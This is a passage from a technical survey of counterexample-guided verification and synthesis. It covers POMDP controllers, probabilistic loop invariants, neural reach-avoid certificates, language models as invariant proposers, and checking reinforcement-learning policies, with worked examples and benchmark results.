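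The experiments used six benchmarks with 81 to about 131,000 models each. SAYNT and ordinary gradient methods could not process the full sets, so Galesloot and colleagues first gave every method the same ten models. The new method had the best robust value on four of the six benchmarks, ahead of the best competitor by 5% to 21% of its own value. SAYNT was 5% to 6% better on the other two.

They then evaluated the controllers on the full sets. On the largest set, a power-management problem, a controller trained on ten models achieved 91% of the robust value of one trained on the full set, and the best competitor achieved 64%. But on a smaller benchmark with 1,600 models, the controller trained on ten models was 23% better than the one trained on all of them. Each run was limited to one hour, so considering more models left less time to improve the controller.

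### Learning a controller from a planner

A planner such as DESPOT recommends each action while the system is running, by simulating possible futures from the current history. This approach scales well but provides no guarantee before deployment. CPLUS, a 2026 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, turns such recommendations into a finite-state controller and verifies it.

CPLUS uses a version of L*, a 1987 algorithm for learning automata from queries. It keeps a table whose rows are observation histories, whose columns are possible continuations, and whose entries are the actions the planner recommends. If two rows have the same entries, CPLUS gives their histories the same memory state, on the assumption that the controller doesn't need to distinguish them.

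Storm then checks the resulting controller. If it isn't safe enough, Storm returns a set of failing paths whose total probability exceeds the permitted risk. CPLUS searches these for a path where the controller's action differs from the planner's recommendation. It adds part of this path as a new column, which separates histories that previously seemed the same. If there is no such path, the planner's policy also exceeds the permitted risk, and CPLUS stops without finding a safe controller.

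In one example, a robot must stay on a small grid and avoid bad cells with a probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9. From the planner's first recommendation, CPLUS builds a controller that always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and the first four moves all succeed with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The planner recommends moving up after three moves to the right, so this controller deviates from its advice. The next controller has four memory states and moves right three times before alternating between two safe cells. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is above the required 0.7.

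Any controller CPLUS returns has passed the model check, even if the planner is unreliable. CPLUS is guaranteed to find a controller only if the planner follows a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement with some margin. DESPOT maximises a discounted reward, which only approximates the probability of staying safe forever. Chakraborty and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 throughout and did not calculate the resulting error for each model. For goals the system has to reach, CPLUS needs a deadline, because its counterexamples are finite paths.

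They compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's belief exploration, allowing up to 600 seconds:

| Task and required probability | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20 × 20 grids, 0.5 | solved 0 of 5 | solved 4 of 5, 0.01 s | solved 0 of 5 |
| Hallway, 0.99 | 25 memory states, 78 s | 5 memory states, 1.4 s | 0.01 s |
| Long hallway, 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | none found | 1 s |
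| Guess the missing card of 5, 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 s | none found | 8 s |
| Guess the duplicated card of 5, 0.5 | none found | none found | 93 s |
| Refuelling, 0.5 | 3 memory states, 5 s | 1 memory state, 0.07 s | 289 s |

For every task that CPLUS solved in the main results, PAYNT or Storm met the threshold faster. PAYNT was excellent when one or two memory states were enough but often failed when the task needed more. Storm did well on the card games but found no useful policy for the grids, where it explored millions of beliefs without finding a way to stay safe beyond them. Its policies for the hallways were randomised. CPLUS is most useful when a deterministic controller needs a lot of memory. It can also use Storm's policy in place of the planner, which cut the missing-card task to 16 seconds and 47 memory states. The comparison didn't include SAYNT, so it doesn't show whether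 CPLUS improves on the 2023 combination.

### Several agents and readable policies

Some systems have several agents that can't share their observations, so each agent's controller has its own observations, memory and holes. For two agents with four actions and five observations each, there are 1,024², or about a million, pairs of memoryless controllers. A central memoryless controller that receives both observations has 25 combined observations and 16 combined actions, so there are 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰, possible controllers. The decentralised search is smaller, but the best pair it can find may perform worse than the best central controller because neither agent can react to what only the other observes.

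A belief-based method doesn't transfer directly to this setting, because the agents have different information and therefore no common belief. The search over holes only needs a stricter definition of consistency, which requires each agent's choice to depend on its own observation and memory. The coloured MDPs from the previous section can express this requirement. If all agents run the same program, as in Herman's protocol, they can share their holes, so the number of designs doesn't grow with the number of agents.

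Engineers may also want a controller they can read. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing policy, such as one from Storm, and uses L* to turn it into a small automaton. In the paper's example, a robot starts in a random cell of a two-by-two grid and has to reach the bottom right. The original policy is a table of observation histories and actions, but the automaton needs only two rules: go right in the cells on the left, and go down in the top right cell.

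The learned automaton can reproduce the original policy exactly. Alternatively, Bork and colleagues let it replace decisions that the original policy marks as uncertain, for example where Storm stopped exploring. This often makes the automaton smaller and can improve its value, but the new decisions are guesses, so the modified controller must be model checked separately.

A decision tree is another readable form. Each inner node tests a variable, and each leaf contains an action. The best power manager with one queue fits into a tree with a single test, which makes it idle if the queue is empty and active otherwise. A tool can search for such trees by treating the tests and the actions as holes. With 20 possible tests and three actions, a tree with three inner nodes and four leaves has 20³ · 3⁴ = 648,000 versions. Choosing separately among three actions in each of 100 states would give 3¹⁰⁰,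 or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, policies.

Converting a finished policy into an equivalent tree preserves its value, but the tree may be too large to read. The solver-based method by Heck and colleagues can instead search directly for trees of a limited size, which keeps the result small but may lower its value. If no tree within the limit meets the requirement, the engineer can allow the tree another test and search again.

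## Finding invariants and certificates with a proposer and a checker

The search for a controller relied on a model checker, which needs a finite list of states or a finite approximation. A program with an unbounded counter and a pendulum whose angle can be any real number both have infinitely many states. Abstraction refinement, described in the fourth section, is one way to bound the behaviour of such a program. Another is to search for a proof in the form of a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies a few local conditions. This search follows the CEGIS loop, with functions as candidates and states that violate a condition as counterexamples.

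### Functions that never rise in expectation

Suppose a loop stops with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise adds 1 to x. The task is to bound the average value of x when the loop stops. A natural guess is the current x plus a constant a, which gives the candidate

I = x + a while the loop is running, and I = x once it has stopped.

The checker compares the value of I before a round with its expected value afterwards. From a running state, the expected value is

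½ · x + ½ · (x + 1 + a) = x + ½ + a/2.

With a = 0.5, the candidate fails at x = 0, because I is 0.5 before the round and 0.75 on average after it. The proposer substitutes x = 0 into the condition and keeps a as an unknown, which gives ½ + a/2 ≤ a, so a must be at least 1. The next candidate, a = 1, passes in every state because both sides equal x + 1. It is also exact, because the loop adds 1 on average (0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on).

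A function that passes this test is an inductive invariant. In general, let f be the quantity of interest at the end of the loop. Let Φ(I)(s) be f(s) if the loop has stopped in state s, and the expected value of I after one more round otherwise. A non-negative function I is an inductive invariant if

Φ(I)(s) ≤ I(s) for every state s.

I(s) is then an upper bound on the expected final value of f for a loop that starts in s. Applying the inequality n times shows that runs that stop within n rounds contribute at most I(s) to this expectation, and as n grows, these include every run that ever stops. If f is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, I bounds the failure probability.

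Adding 1 to the expected value in each round, as with the expected costs in the first section, gives a bound on the running time instead.

### Templates and counterexample states

Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, automated this search in the tool cegispro2. Their main example sends 8 million packets over a channel that loses each one with probability 0.001. The program resends lost packets but gives up after ten losses in a row. Its Markov chain has about 80 million states, which cegispro2 never builds. Instead, the tool starts with a template for the failure probability:

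α · sent + β · fail + γ while the transmission is running, 1 after a failure, and 0 after a success.

Here, "sent" is the number of delivered packets and "fail" the number of consecutive losses. The first candidate sets α, β and γ to 0. The checker, an SMT solver, returns the state with one packet left to deliver and nine losses in a row. The next attempt fails with probability 0.001, but the candidate's value is 0. The proposer therefore adds the constraint

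0.001 ≤ 7,999,999α + 9β + γ,

which excludes every choice of α, β and γ on the wrong side of a plane. Because such constraints are linear, the proposer can find the next candidate by linear programming. After six of them, cegispro2 found an invariant that proves a failure probability of at most 0.9.

The true probability is around 10⁻²³, since ten losses in a row have a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The bound is loose because the template is linear. After nine losses near the end of the transmission, the function has to be about 0.001, so each loss has to add about a ninth of that, or 0.00011. Even a single loss, which is practically harmless, therefore raises the bound. Over 8 million packets, this adds up to 8,000,000 · 0.001 · 0.00011, or about 0.89. Batz and colleagues confirm that no choice of α, β and γ can prove a bound of 0.8.

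If the constraints have no solution, the template contains no suitable invariant. cegispro2 then divides the state space into regions, with a separate linear function for each. It can cut the range of every variable into equal parts, or separate the states where the last candidate satisfied the condition from those where it did not. It can also let the solver choose where to cut, but this was not competitive because the formulas become much harder to solve. With more regions, the tool proved a bound of 0.05 for every number of packets up to 8 million and every limit of at least five losses in a row.

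For a finite-state program, some division into regions always works, if necessary with one region per state. An infinite-state program may have no invariant of this form. The experiments compared cegispro2 with the model checker Storm, using exact arithmetic, a limit of two hours and 8 GB of memory. The times are for increasingly strict thresholds and the best of the three ways to divide the states:

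| Program | States | Storm | cegispro2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet transmission, 8 billion packets | 10¹⁰ | out of memory | 11 s, 54 s, 56 s |
| Network address protocol | 10⁸ | out of memory | under 1 s, under 1 s, 63 s |
| Long chain with a rare exit | 10¹² | out of memory | 1 s, 24 s, 4,933 s |
| Random walk on a small grid | 100 | under 1 s | 1 s, 2 s |
| Random walk on a large grid | 10⁶ | 11 s | timeout |

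The number of states matters less here than how well a few linear pieces can approximate the true probabilities. Batz and colleagues did not determine whether better regions would help with the large grid or whether linear pieces are unsuitable for it.

### Lower bounds need extra conditions

Reversing the inequality gives a sub-invariant, a function with I(s) ≤ Φ(I)(s). A sub-invariant can prove that an expected value is high enough if the chain has finitely many states and every run ends. The chains in the third section met both conditions, so the certificates there could use this direction to prove that a failure probability is too high.

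With infinitely many states, the reversed inequality can give a false bound even if the loop stops with certainty. For the example loop, take the function x + 1 + 2ˣ while the loop is running and x afterwards. Its expected value after a round is

½ · x + ½ · (x + 2 + 2ˣ⁺¹) = x + 1 + 2ˣ,

exactly its value before the round. The function therefore satisfies both inequalities. At x = 0 its value is 2, which is a valid upper bound, but the true average is 1, so 2 is wrong as a lower bound. The probability that the loop is still running halves in each round while 2ˣ doubles, so the excess never disappears from the calculation.

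Batz and colleagues use a stricter rule by Hark and colleagues. The loop's expected number of rounds must be finite from every starting state, and the expected size of the change in I during a round must stay below a fixed constant. The second condition excludes 2ˣ. Proving both conditions takes extra time. In most cases where cegispro2 ran out of time or memory, no sub-invariant in the template met the second condition.

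### Learning an invariant from program runs

Templates limit the search to functions of a chosen form. The tool Exist, which Bao, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Invariant Learning for Probabilistic Programs*, presented, instead treats the search as a regression problem:

1. Generate simple expressions from the program's variables, such as sums and products.
2. Choose 500 random starting states, run the program 500 times from each, and record the average outcome.
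3. Fit a decision tree whose leaves contain formulas made from these expressions.
4. Round the coefficients in several ways and turn the results into candidate functions.
5. Use a computer algebra system to find the states where a candidate violates its condition by the largest margin. If there are none, return the candidate.
6. Otherwise, add 30 copies of each counterexample to the starting states, together with new random ones, and run the program again.

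Candidates can contain products of variables and unknown probabilities. For a loop that stops with probability p and otherwise adds 1 to z, Exist found z + (1 − p)/p in about 16 seconds. With p = 1/2, this is the invariant from the first example. For a gambler who plays until the fortune x reaches 0 or y, Exist found that the expected number of rounds is x · (y − x).

Bao and colleagues tested Exist on a 2020 laptop with a five-minute limit. It found exact invariants, where both sides of the condition must be equal, for 14 of 18 problems, and sub-invariants for 27 of 34. Sub-invariants require a different learning step, in which Exist runs only one round from each state and then trains a neural network that it can convert into a decision tree. This training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

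Noise in the data explains some of the failures. One program has the exact invariant z + 2.625n while it is running. Exist proposed candidates such as z + 2.63n − 0.02, which predict the average outcome well but are not exact invariants. New samples could also undo several rounds of progress.

Batz and colleagues later compared cegispro2 with Exist on sub-invariants, and cegispro2 did better on 30 of 32 problems. On many, it took about a tenth of a second, while Exist took more than half a minute. But cegispro2 does not support unknown probabilities, so Batz and colleagues had to replace each one with specific numbers. They also point out that Exist does not check the extra conditions needed for lower bounds, so some of the sub-invariants it finds might not prove a lower bound.

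### A certificate for a neural controller

A similar proof can cover a physical system controlled by a neural network. The state is a list of real numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and random disturbances affect each step. The system meets a reach-avoid requirement if, with probability at least p, it reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe region.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this requirement, the reach-avoid supermartingale. In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. The certificate is a continuous function V over the states with four conditions:

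- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step in expectation, in every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or less, is at least 10 in unsafe states, and falls in expectation until the system reaches the target. An unsafe run must therefore raise V at least tenfold. A gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten. By the same inequality, the system reaches a state with V ≥ 10 with probability at most 0.1.

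The gambler's inequality alone would allow a system that avoids danger but never reaches the target. The fixed decrease ε rules this out, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average forever without becoming negative. So with probability 1 the system reaches either the target or a state with V ≥ 10. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

Dividing V by 10 shows how this relates to an inductive invariant. V/10 is at most 0.1 at the start and at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected value never rises, so it bounds the probability of failure. The method cannot certify p = 1 if there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

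### Checking infinitely many states on a grid

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the controller and V as neural networks. Checking the expected decrease is the hardest part, because there are infinitely many states and no formula for the expected value of a neural network. Their checker divides the range of the disturbances into intervals, computes an upper bound on V for each, and weights these bounds by the intervals' probabilities. It does this only for states on a grid, and requires a margin large enough to cover the states between them.

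The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has the Lipschitz constant L_V, moving the state by a distance τ changes V by at most L_V · τ. The system's dynamics and the controller have constants L_f and L_π. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the checker requires that at each relevant grid point x

expected next value of V < V(x) − τ · K, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

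The final 1 in K accounts for the change in V between x and a nearby state. The rest of K accounts for the change in the next value of V, since a nearby state may lead to a different action and a different next state. For the initial and unsafe regions, the checker computes bounds on V over whole grid cells.

Suppose L_V = 10, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, so that K = 40. If V falls by 0.1 in expectation at every grid point, τ must be below 0.0025. For a state space with sides of length 1, the grid then needs about 160,000 cells in two dimensions, 216 million in three, and 410 billion in four. A certificate with a smaller expected decrease or a steeper slope needs a finer grid.

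A grid point can fail the test without being a real violation. If V does not fall at the point itself, a finer grid cannot help, and the certificate or the controller has to change. If V falls by less than the margin, the certificate may still be valid, and a finer grid could confirm it.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

The training loop of Žikelić and colleagues starts with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the target and penalties for entering the unsafe region. The loop then trains V and continues to adjust the controller. The loss adds up the violations of the conditions on a set of training states and penalises large Lipschitz constants. After each failed check, the loop adds the violating grid points to the training states and uses a finer grid for the next check.

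A smoother controller can allow the check to use a coarser grid. Only the checker's bounds over the whole state space count as a proof. Training estimates expected values from a few random samples, so a loss of zero would not be enough.

Each network had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a limit of three hours. The results show the highest probability for which the loop found a certificate. The comparison method first finds a certificate for reaching the target, then calculates how much safety it happens to guarantee:

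| Task | Joint reach-avoid certificate | Reachability first, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed |

These are guaranteed minimum probabilities, so the controllers may do better in practice. In a second experiment, the initial controllers had only a fifth of the usual training. With the controller fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the controller, it certified minimum probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but it still found no certificate for the pendulum. Joint training can repair some weak controllers, but it needs a reasonable starting point.

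### High probabilities and more dimensions

High thresholds are difficult because V has to rise from 1 in the initial region to 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region. If these regions are a distance D apart, the Lipschitz constant of V must be at least (1/(1 − p) − 1)/D. The solution that Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, proposed is to train the network to represent the logarithm of V. The network then only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)). For regions one unit apart, the smallest possible Lipschitz constants are:

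| Required probability | Ordinary certificate | Logarithmic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The logarithm makes the condition on the expected decrease harder to satisfy, but Badings and colleagues found that the smaller range matters more in practice. Finding the exact Lipschitz constants of neural networks is intractable, so they use upper bounds and compute tighter ones. Their checker refines the grid only at points where a finer grid could remove the violation. With these changes, they consistently verified requirements with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

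More recent methods also try to avoid a uniform grid. *Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies systems with neural controllers by branch and bound. The checker computes linear bounds on the network's output for a whole region. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the region or treats the active and inactive cases of a particular neuron separately. It stops when every part meets the requirement or one part contains a real counterexample. A graphics processor can check many parts at once. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to a related type of safety certificate.

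For systems in continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained valid certificates for a random growth process with three to five dimensions, where a 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues found none. The paper also trained controllers with certificates for a reach-avoid probability of 95% on three tasks, including a noisy pendulum with limited force and a chaotic system. The control tasks had only two or three dimensions, and some runs in the paper's comparison ran out of memory. A robot with a dozen joint angles and speeds is still far beyond these examples.

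Reinforcement learning may also supply candidates directly. It often computes a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) investigates using such functions as certificates.

### Language models as proposers

The proposer can be something other than a solver or a regression method. For the first example, a language model could read the loop and suggest "x + 1 while running", and the checker would test this suggestion like any other. A poor proposer slows the search, but if the checker and its proof rule are correct, every invariant the checker accepts is valid.

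*Quokka* (2025) shows how this works for programs without probabilities. A language model proposes a statement q that should hold at the start of each loop iteration. The verifier then checks separately whether q always holds and whether the program meets its requirement assuming q. If both checks succeed, the program is correct. If the requirement fails when q is assumed, the program has a real error even if q is false, because an assumption can only exclude runs. If q is false but the requirement holds when q is assumed, the checks don't settle whether the program is correct.

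Language models can also use more detailed feedback than a failed state. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), the verifier reports which conditions a proposed invariant violates. The model then writes a step-by-step argument for why a violated condition should hold, and a second model translates the argument into logical implications. A checker finds the incorrect steps, and the first model uses them to revise the invariant. Errors in the translation can affect only the feedback, because the verifier still checks the final invariant against the program.

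The number of attempts determines whether a language model saves time. *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025) reports that models without examples or special training often needed many attempts, and therefore many calls to the verifier. Many of the systems it covers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so this finding may not apply to current models. One way to use partly wrong answers is to split them into smaller statements, discard the false ones with a bounded model checker, and recombine the rest. The survey also lists SynVer, a system in which the model proposes whole C programs.

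There is less evidence for systems with probabilities or continuous states. *BarrierBench* (2025) evaluates language models on safety verification for dynamical systems, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses SMT solvers and the proof assistant Lean to check certificates from a language model. *Caesar* (2026) presents a verifier for probabilistic programs that uses the SMT solver Z3 and supports upper and lower bounds. It lists invariant discovery with language models as future work, along with a standard set of benchmarks for comparing tools.

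### When the checker is wrong

An incorrect checker can accept a wrong candidate as proven. On one of Exist's 18 benchmarks, the computer algebra system, Wolfram Alpha, found no counterexample to some complicated candidates, and Exist accepted them although they were wrong. Failing to find a counterexample proves a candidate correct only if the search method is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists.

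The proof rule is also part of the checker. The function x + 1 + 2ˣ satisfies the sub-invariant condition in every state, so a perfect solver would accept it, but this condition alone doesn't prove that the function is a lower bound. For neural certificates, the calculation also depends on a valid Lipschitz constant for the system's dynamics, which Žikelić and colleagues assume the user provides. If the true constant is larger than the one provided, V may rise between grid points without the checker detecting it.

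### When the loop finds no proof

A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe. The packet example has a failure probability of about 10⁻²³, yet its first template cannot prove a bound of 0.8. For this kind of template, the failure is clear because the proposer's constraints have no solution. In other cases, the loop runs until it times out, and the user has to work out why.

One cause is a series of nearly identical counterexamples. Batz and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that sets an error flag with probability 0.01 per round and otherwise adds 1 to x, until x reaches 100. The template for the probability of an error is βx + γ while the loop is running. For x up to 98, a counterexample gives the constraint

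γ ≥ 1 + (99 − x) · β.

If β = −0.01, the state x = 1 requires γ ≥ 0.02, and x = 2 requires γ ≥ 0.03. A checker that returns the states in this order raises γ by only 0.01 at a time, whereas returning x = 98 would require γ ≥ 0.99 immediately. The checker in cegispro2 therefore looks for a counterexample at least a certain distance from the last one. It doubles this distance when it finds one and halves it when it doesn't.

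If the counterexamples are already diverse, a growing number of them suggests that the template fits poorly. For the long chain in the table, one way of dividing the states needed 66 counterexamples, three linear pieces and one second at the loosest threshold. At the strictest, it needed 503 counterexamples, 23 pieces and more than an hour. A user can accept a looser bound or try a different type of function.

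When candidates are learned, the loop may stay close to a solution without reaching it. For example, Exist produced 2.63 instead of 2.625. More samples reduce the noise, but once the form of the function is clear, a solver that computes the coefficients exactly often works better.

For neural certificates, the failing grid points help locate the problem. If V rises at the points themselves and the same region keeps failing after retraining, the controller probably behaves badly there. If most points fail only because of the margin, the Lipschitz constants are too large or the grid is too coarse. Reducing the Lipschitz constants is usually better than refining the grid, because halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by four in two dimensions and by 32 in five.

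## Checking, repairing and replacing policies learned by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment (usually a simulator), receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. Deep reinforcement learning stores the policy in a neural network, which can handle far more states than a table of actions but may behave badly in states that training rarely reached.

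If the failure probability of such a network must stay below a bound, an engineer can use counterexamples to check the network as it is, to try to repair it by further training, or to replace it with a controller that is easier to verify.

### Building an abstraction around a network

A model checker could in principle compute a fixed policy's failure probability directly, but the number of states is an obstacle. Merging states into blocks reduces this number, but the tool then has to determine what the policy network does across a whole block.

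*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) combines the probabilistic CEGAR loop from the fourth section with a solver for neural networks. Its method, policy predicate abstraction, works on systems whose variables are bounded integers. The network reads these variables and has one output per action. The environment may also have nondeterministic choices, and the method assumes the worst case for these.

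In ordinary predicate abstraction, an action is available in a block if at least one of the block's states allows it. Here, the network must also choose the action in that state. For each possible abstract transition, a solver therefore looks for a state in the block where the action is allowed, the network chooses it, and it leads to the given successor blocks.

The condition on the network takes the most computation to check. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With two cases per neuron, a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases. Vinzent and colleagues use Marabou, a solver specialised in such networks, and save time with approximate checks that let the variables take fractional values. If there is no solution even when fractions are allowed, there is none in whole numbers.

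As in probabilistic CEGAR, the highest failure probability in the abstract model is an upper bound on the policy's failure probability. This bound is often lower than the bound for the whole system, because the model omits from each block the actions that the network never chooses there.

### False alarms caused by the network

Suppose a delivery truck carries one package and has battery level 3 out of 10. It can load a second package or drive. If it drives with two packages, it drops one with probability 0.2. The requirement allows a drop probability of at most 0.1. Under the network's policy, the truck loads a second package only at battery level 6 or more. The battery never recharges, so this truck never loads a second package and never drops anything.

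An abstraction that records the number of packages but not the battery level contains the failing path "load, drive, drop". It includes the loading transition because the network would load at a higher battery level, such as 8. Replaying the path on the environment alone doesn't expose the false alarm, because the environment allows loading at level 3. The tool must also evaluate the network, which drives at level 3 instead of loading. The tool then adds a predicate that separates the two states, such as "battery level at most 3". In the refined model, the truck can no longer load a second package, and the failure probability falls to zero.

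The paths of a probabilistic counterexample must also be possible together, so the tool checks four conditions:

1. The environment allows each path, whatever the policy.
2. Paths with a high enough total probability are possible from the same start state.
3. The network chooses the actions on each of these paths from some start state.
4. The network follows all of them from the same start state.

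The first two checks come from the 2008 method and need less computation because they do not involve the network. If the second or fourth check fails, the tool adds predicates that separate the start states of different paths.

The fourth check examines only one set of paths, so it can miss a real violation in a particular round. The loop still ends with the correct answer because the number of states is finite. The tool can also compute bounds when no threshold is given. It then moves the threshold in steps, 0.05 by default, and keeps the predicates it has already found.

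### Results for small networks

Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 policies on versions of three planning tasks, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In the blocks task, blocks can fall onto the table, and too many blocks on the table count as a failure. In the sliding-tile puzzle, tiles can move into forbidden positions. In the transport task, a truck with more than one package can drop one. Each network had two hidden layers:

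| Task | Neurons per layer | Bounds on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 s |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 s |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 s |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 5,434 s |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | limit reached |

The analysis finished for 16 of the 32 policies. For ten of these, the lower bound reached at least 0.95 while the upper bound stayed at 1. This means that the policy almost certainly fails in the worst case, and the tool only has to find enough real failing paths to establish it. The other six finished runs produced a useful upper bound, as did three unfinished ones. The lowest upper bound for any policy was 0.19, so the experiments show that the method can measure the risk of a bad policy, but not that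 it can certify a good one at a threshold such as 0.01.

The runs failed for two reasons. In most of the unfinished blocks runs, the tool spent nearly all its time analysing counterexamples, some with more than 10,000 paths. In the unfinished puzzle and transport runs, this analysis took at most about a fifth of the time, and building the abstract model presumably took the most time. Some policies use a filter that removes impossible actions before the network's choice takes effect. The filter makes training easier but verification harder, and the analysis finished for only four of these policies.

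Vinzent and colleagues also encoded the networks for five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one problem in 180 seconds, compared with less than 80 seconds for the new method. All other runs of the five tools ran out of time or memory. These tools have no special support for neural networks, and some could process only a rounded version of the network, so the comparison mainly shows that a direct encoding is impractical. The new method does not yet support continuous variables, which the neural certificates in the previous section can handle.

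### Turning a counterexample into behaviour to avoid

When a check fails, the failing paths can guide further training. An early example is apprenticeship learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a reward function. The program assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as closeness to a goal. It looks for weights under which the expert does better than all the policies found so far, computes the best policy for these weights, and repeats until its policy resembles the expert's.

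Demonstrations can contain no sign of a danger. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, give the example of an expert on an eight-by-eight grid where moves sometimes go in a random direction. The expert's policy enters an unsafe area with probability 24.6% within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations are safe. The learner identifies the goal but not the danger, and its policy enters the unsafe area with probability 82.6%.

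Zhou and Li add a model checker to the learning loop. If a policy violates the bound, a second tool returns a counterexample in the form of failing paths. The learner treats these paths like demonstrations of what to avoid. It chooses the reward weights that maximise the smallest value of

k · (R(expert) − R(π)) + (1 − k) · (R(π′) − R(c)),

where R is the expected reward under these weights, π and π′ are safe policies found so far, and c is a counterexample. The first term favours imitating the expert, and the second favours staying away from failures.

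The number k sets the balance and starts at 1, which means pure imitation. After each unsafe policy, k moves halfway towards the last value that produced a safe policy, or towards 0 if no value has yet. After a safe policy, k returns to 1. The loop ends when a safe policy is close enough to the expert's or when k can hardly fall any further. It returns the safe policy closest to the expert's, so the result always meets the bound in the model. The loop needs a safe policy to start with, but that policy can be useless, such as one that never leaves the first cell.

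In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole for up to 200 steps without tilting it too far near the edge of the track:

| Method | Permitted failure probability | Failure probability | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 49.1% | 165 |
| With counterexamples | 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| With counterexamples | 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| With counterexamples | 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | not applicable | 0% | 8 |

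The policy for the 10% limit is safer and better at balancing than the one for 30%, so the search doesn't find the best policy for each limit. On a second task, where a car has to climb a hill without speeding near the edges, a limit of 40% reduced the failure probability from 69.2% to 29.3% and increased the time taken to reach the top from 54 steps to 61. With a limit of 20%, the car never reached the top within the permitted 66 steps.

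The failure probabilities for both tasks come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. Only the step counts come from the simulator. The method also needs a list of all states, and on a grid with 4,096 states one round took about a minute on the hardware of the time. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) extends the approach to several agents, and *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) uses probabilistic counterexamples in reinforcement learning.

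### Retraining networks with memory

A recurrent neural network lets a policy keep memory by passing a list of numbers from each step to the next. Carr, Jansen and colleagues used such networks in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Their loop trains a network, turns it into a policy with finite memory, and model-checks the resulting Markov chain. If the policy violates the requirement, the loop uses a critical subsystem to identify decisions that contribute to the violation, generates new training data for them, and trains the network again.

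Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a 2021 version of this approach doesn't use reinforcement learning. Its network learns from policies for the MDP, which have access to the full state. These policies never need to take a step just to gather information, so they are poor training examples for a controller that does. Hudák and colleagues could not get the 2021 version to run, so they did not compare it directly with their own method, Lexpop.

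Lexpop trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator. If one controller has to work in a whole set of POMDPs, it uses the following loop:

1. Train the network on a small collection of POMDPs, initially just one.
2. Extract a small finite-state controller that imitates the network.
3. Use PAYNT to find the POMDP in which this controller performs worst.
4. Add that POMDP to the collection and return to step 1.

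The gradient method by Galesloot and colleagues, from the section on limited observation, also improves a controller on its worst model, but each gradient step requires a calculation over all states, whereas Lexpop needs only simulated runs for training. With one hour per run, the gradient method was slightly better on the two smallest benchmarks. On a drone benchmark with 3,200 POMDPs of up to 44,000 states, Lexpop's controllers reached the goal with an average worst-case probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the gradient method. Hudák and colleagues had to limit the gradient method to one memory state there because it could not finish its first round with more.

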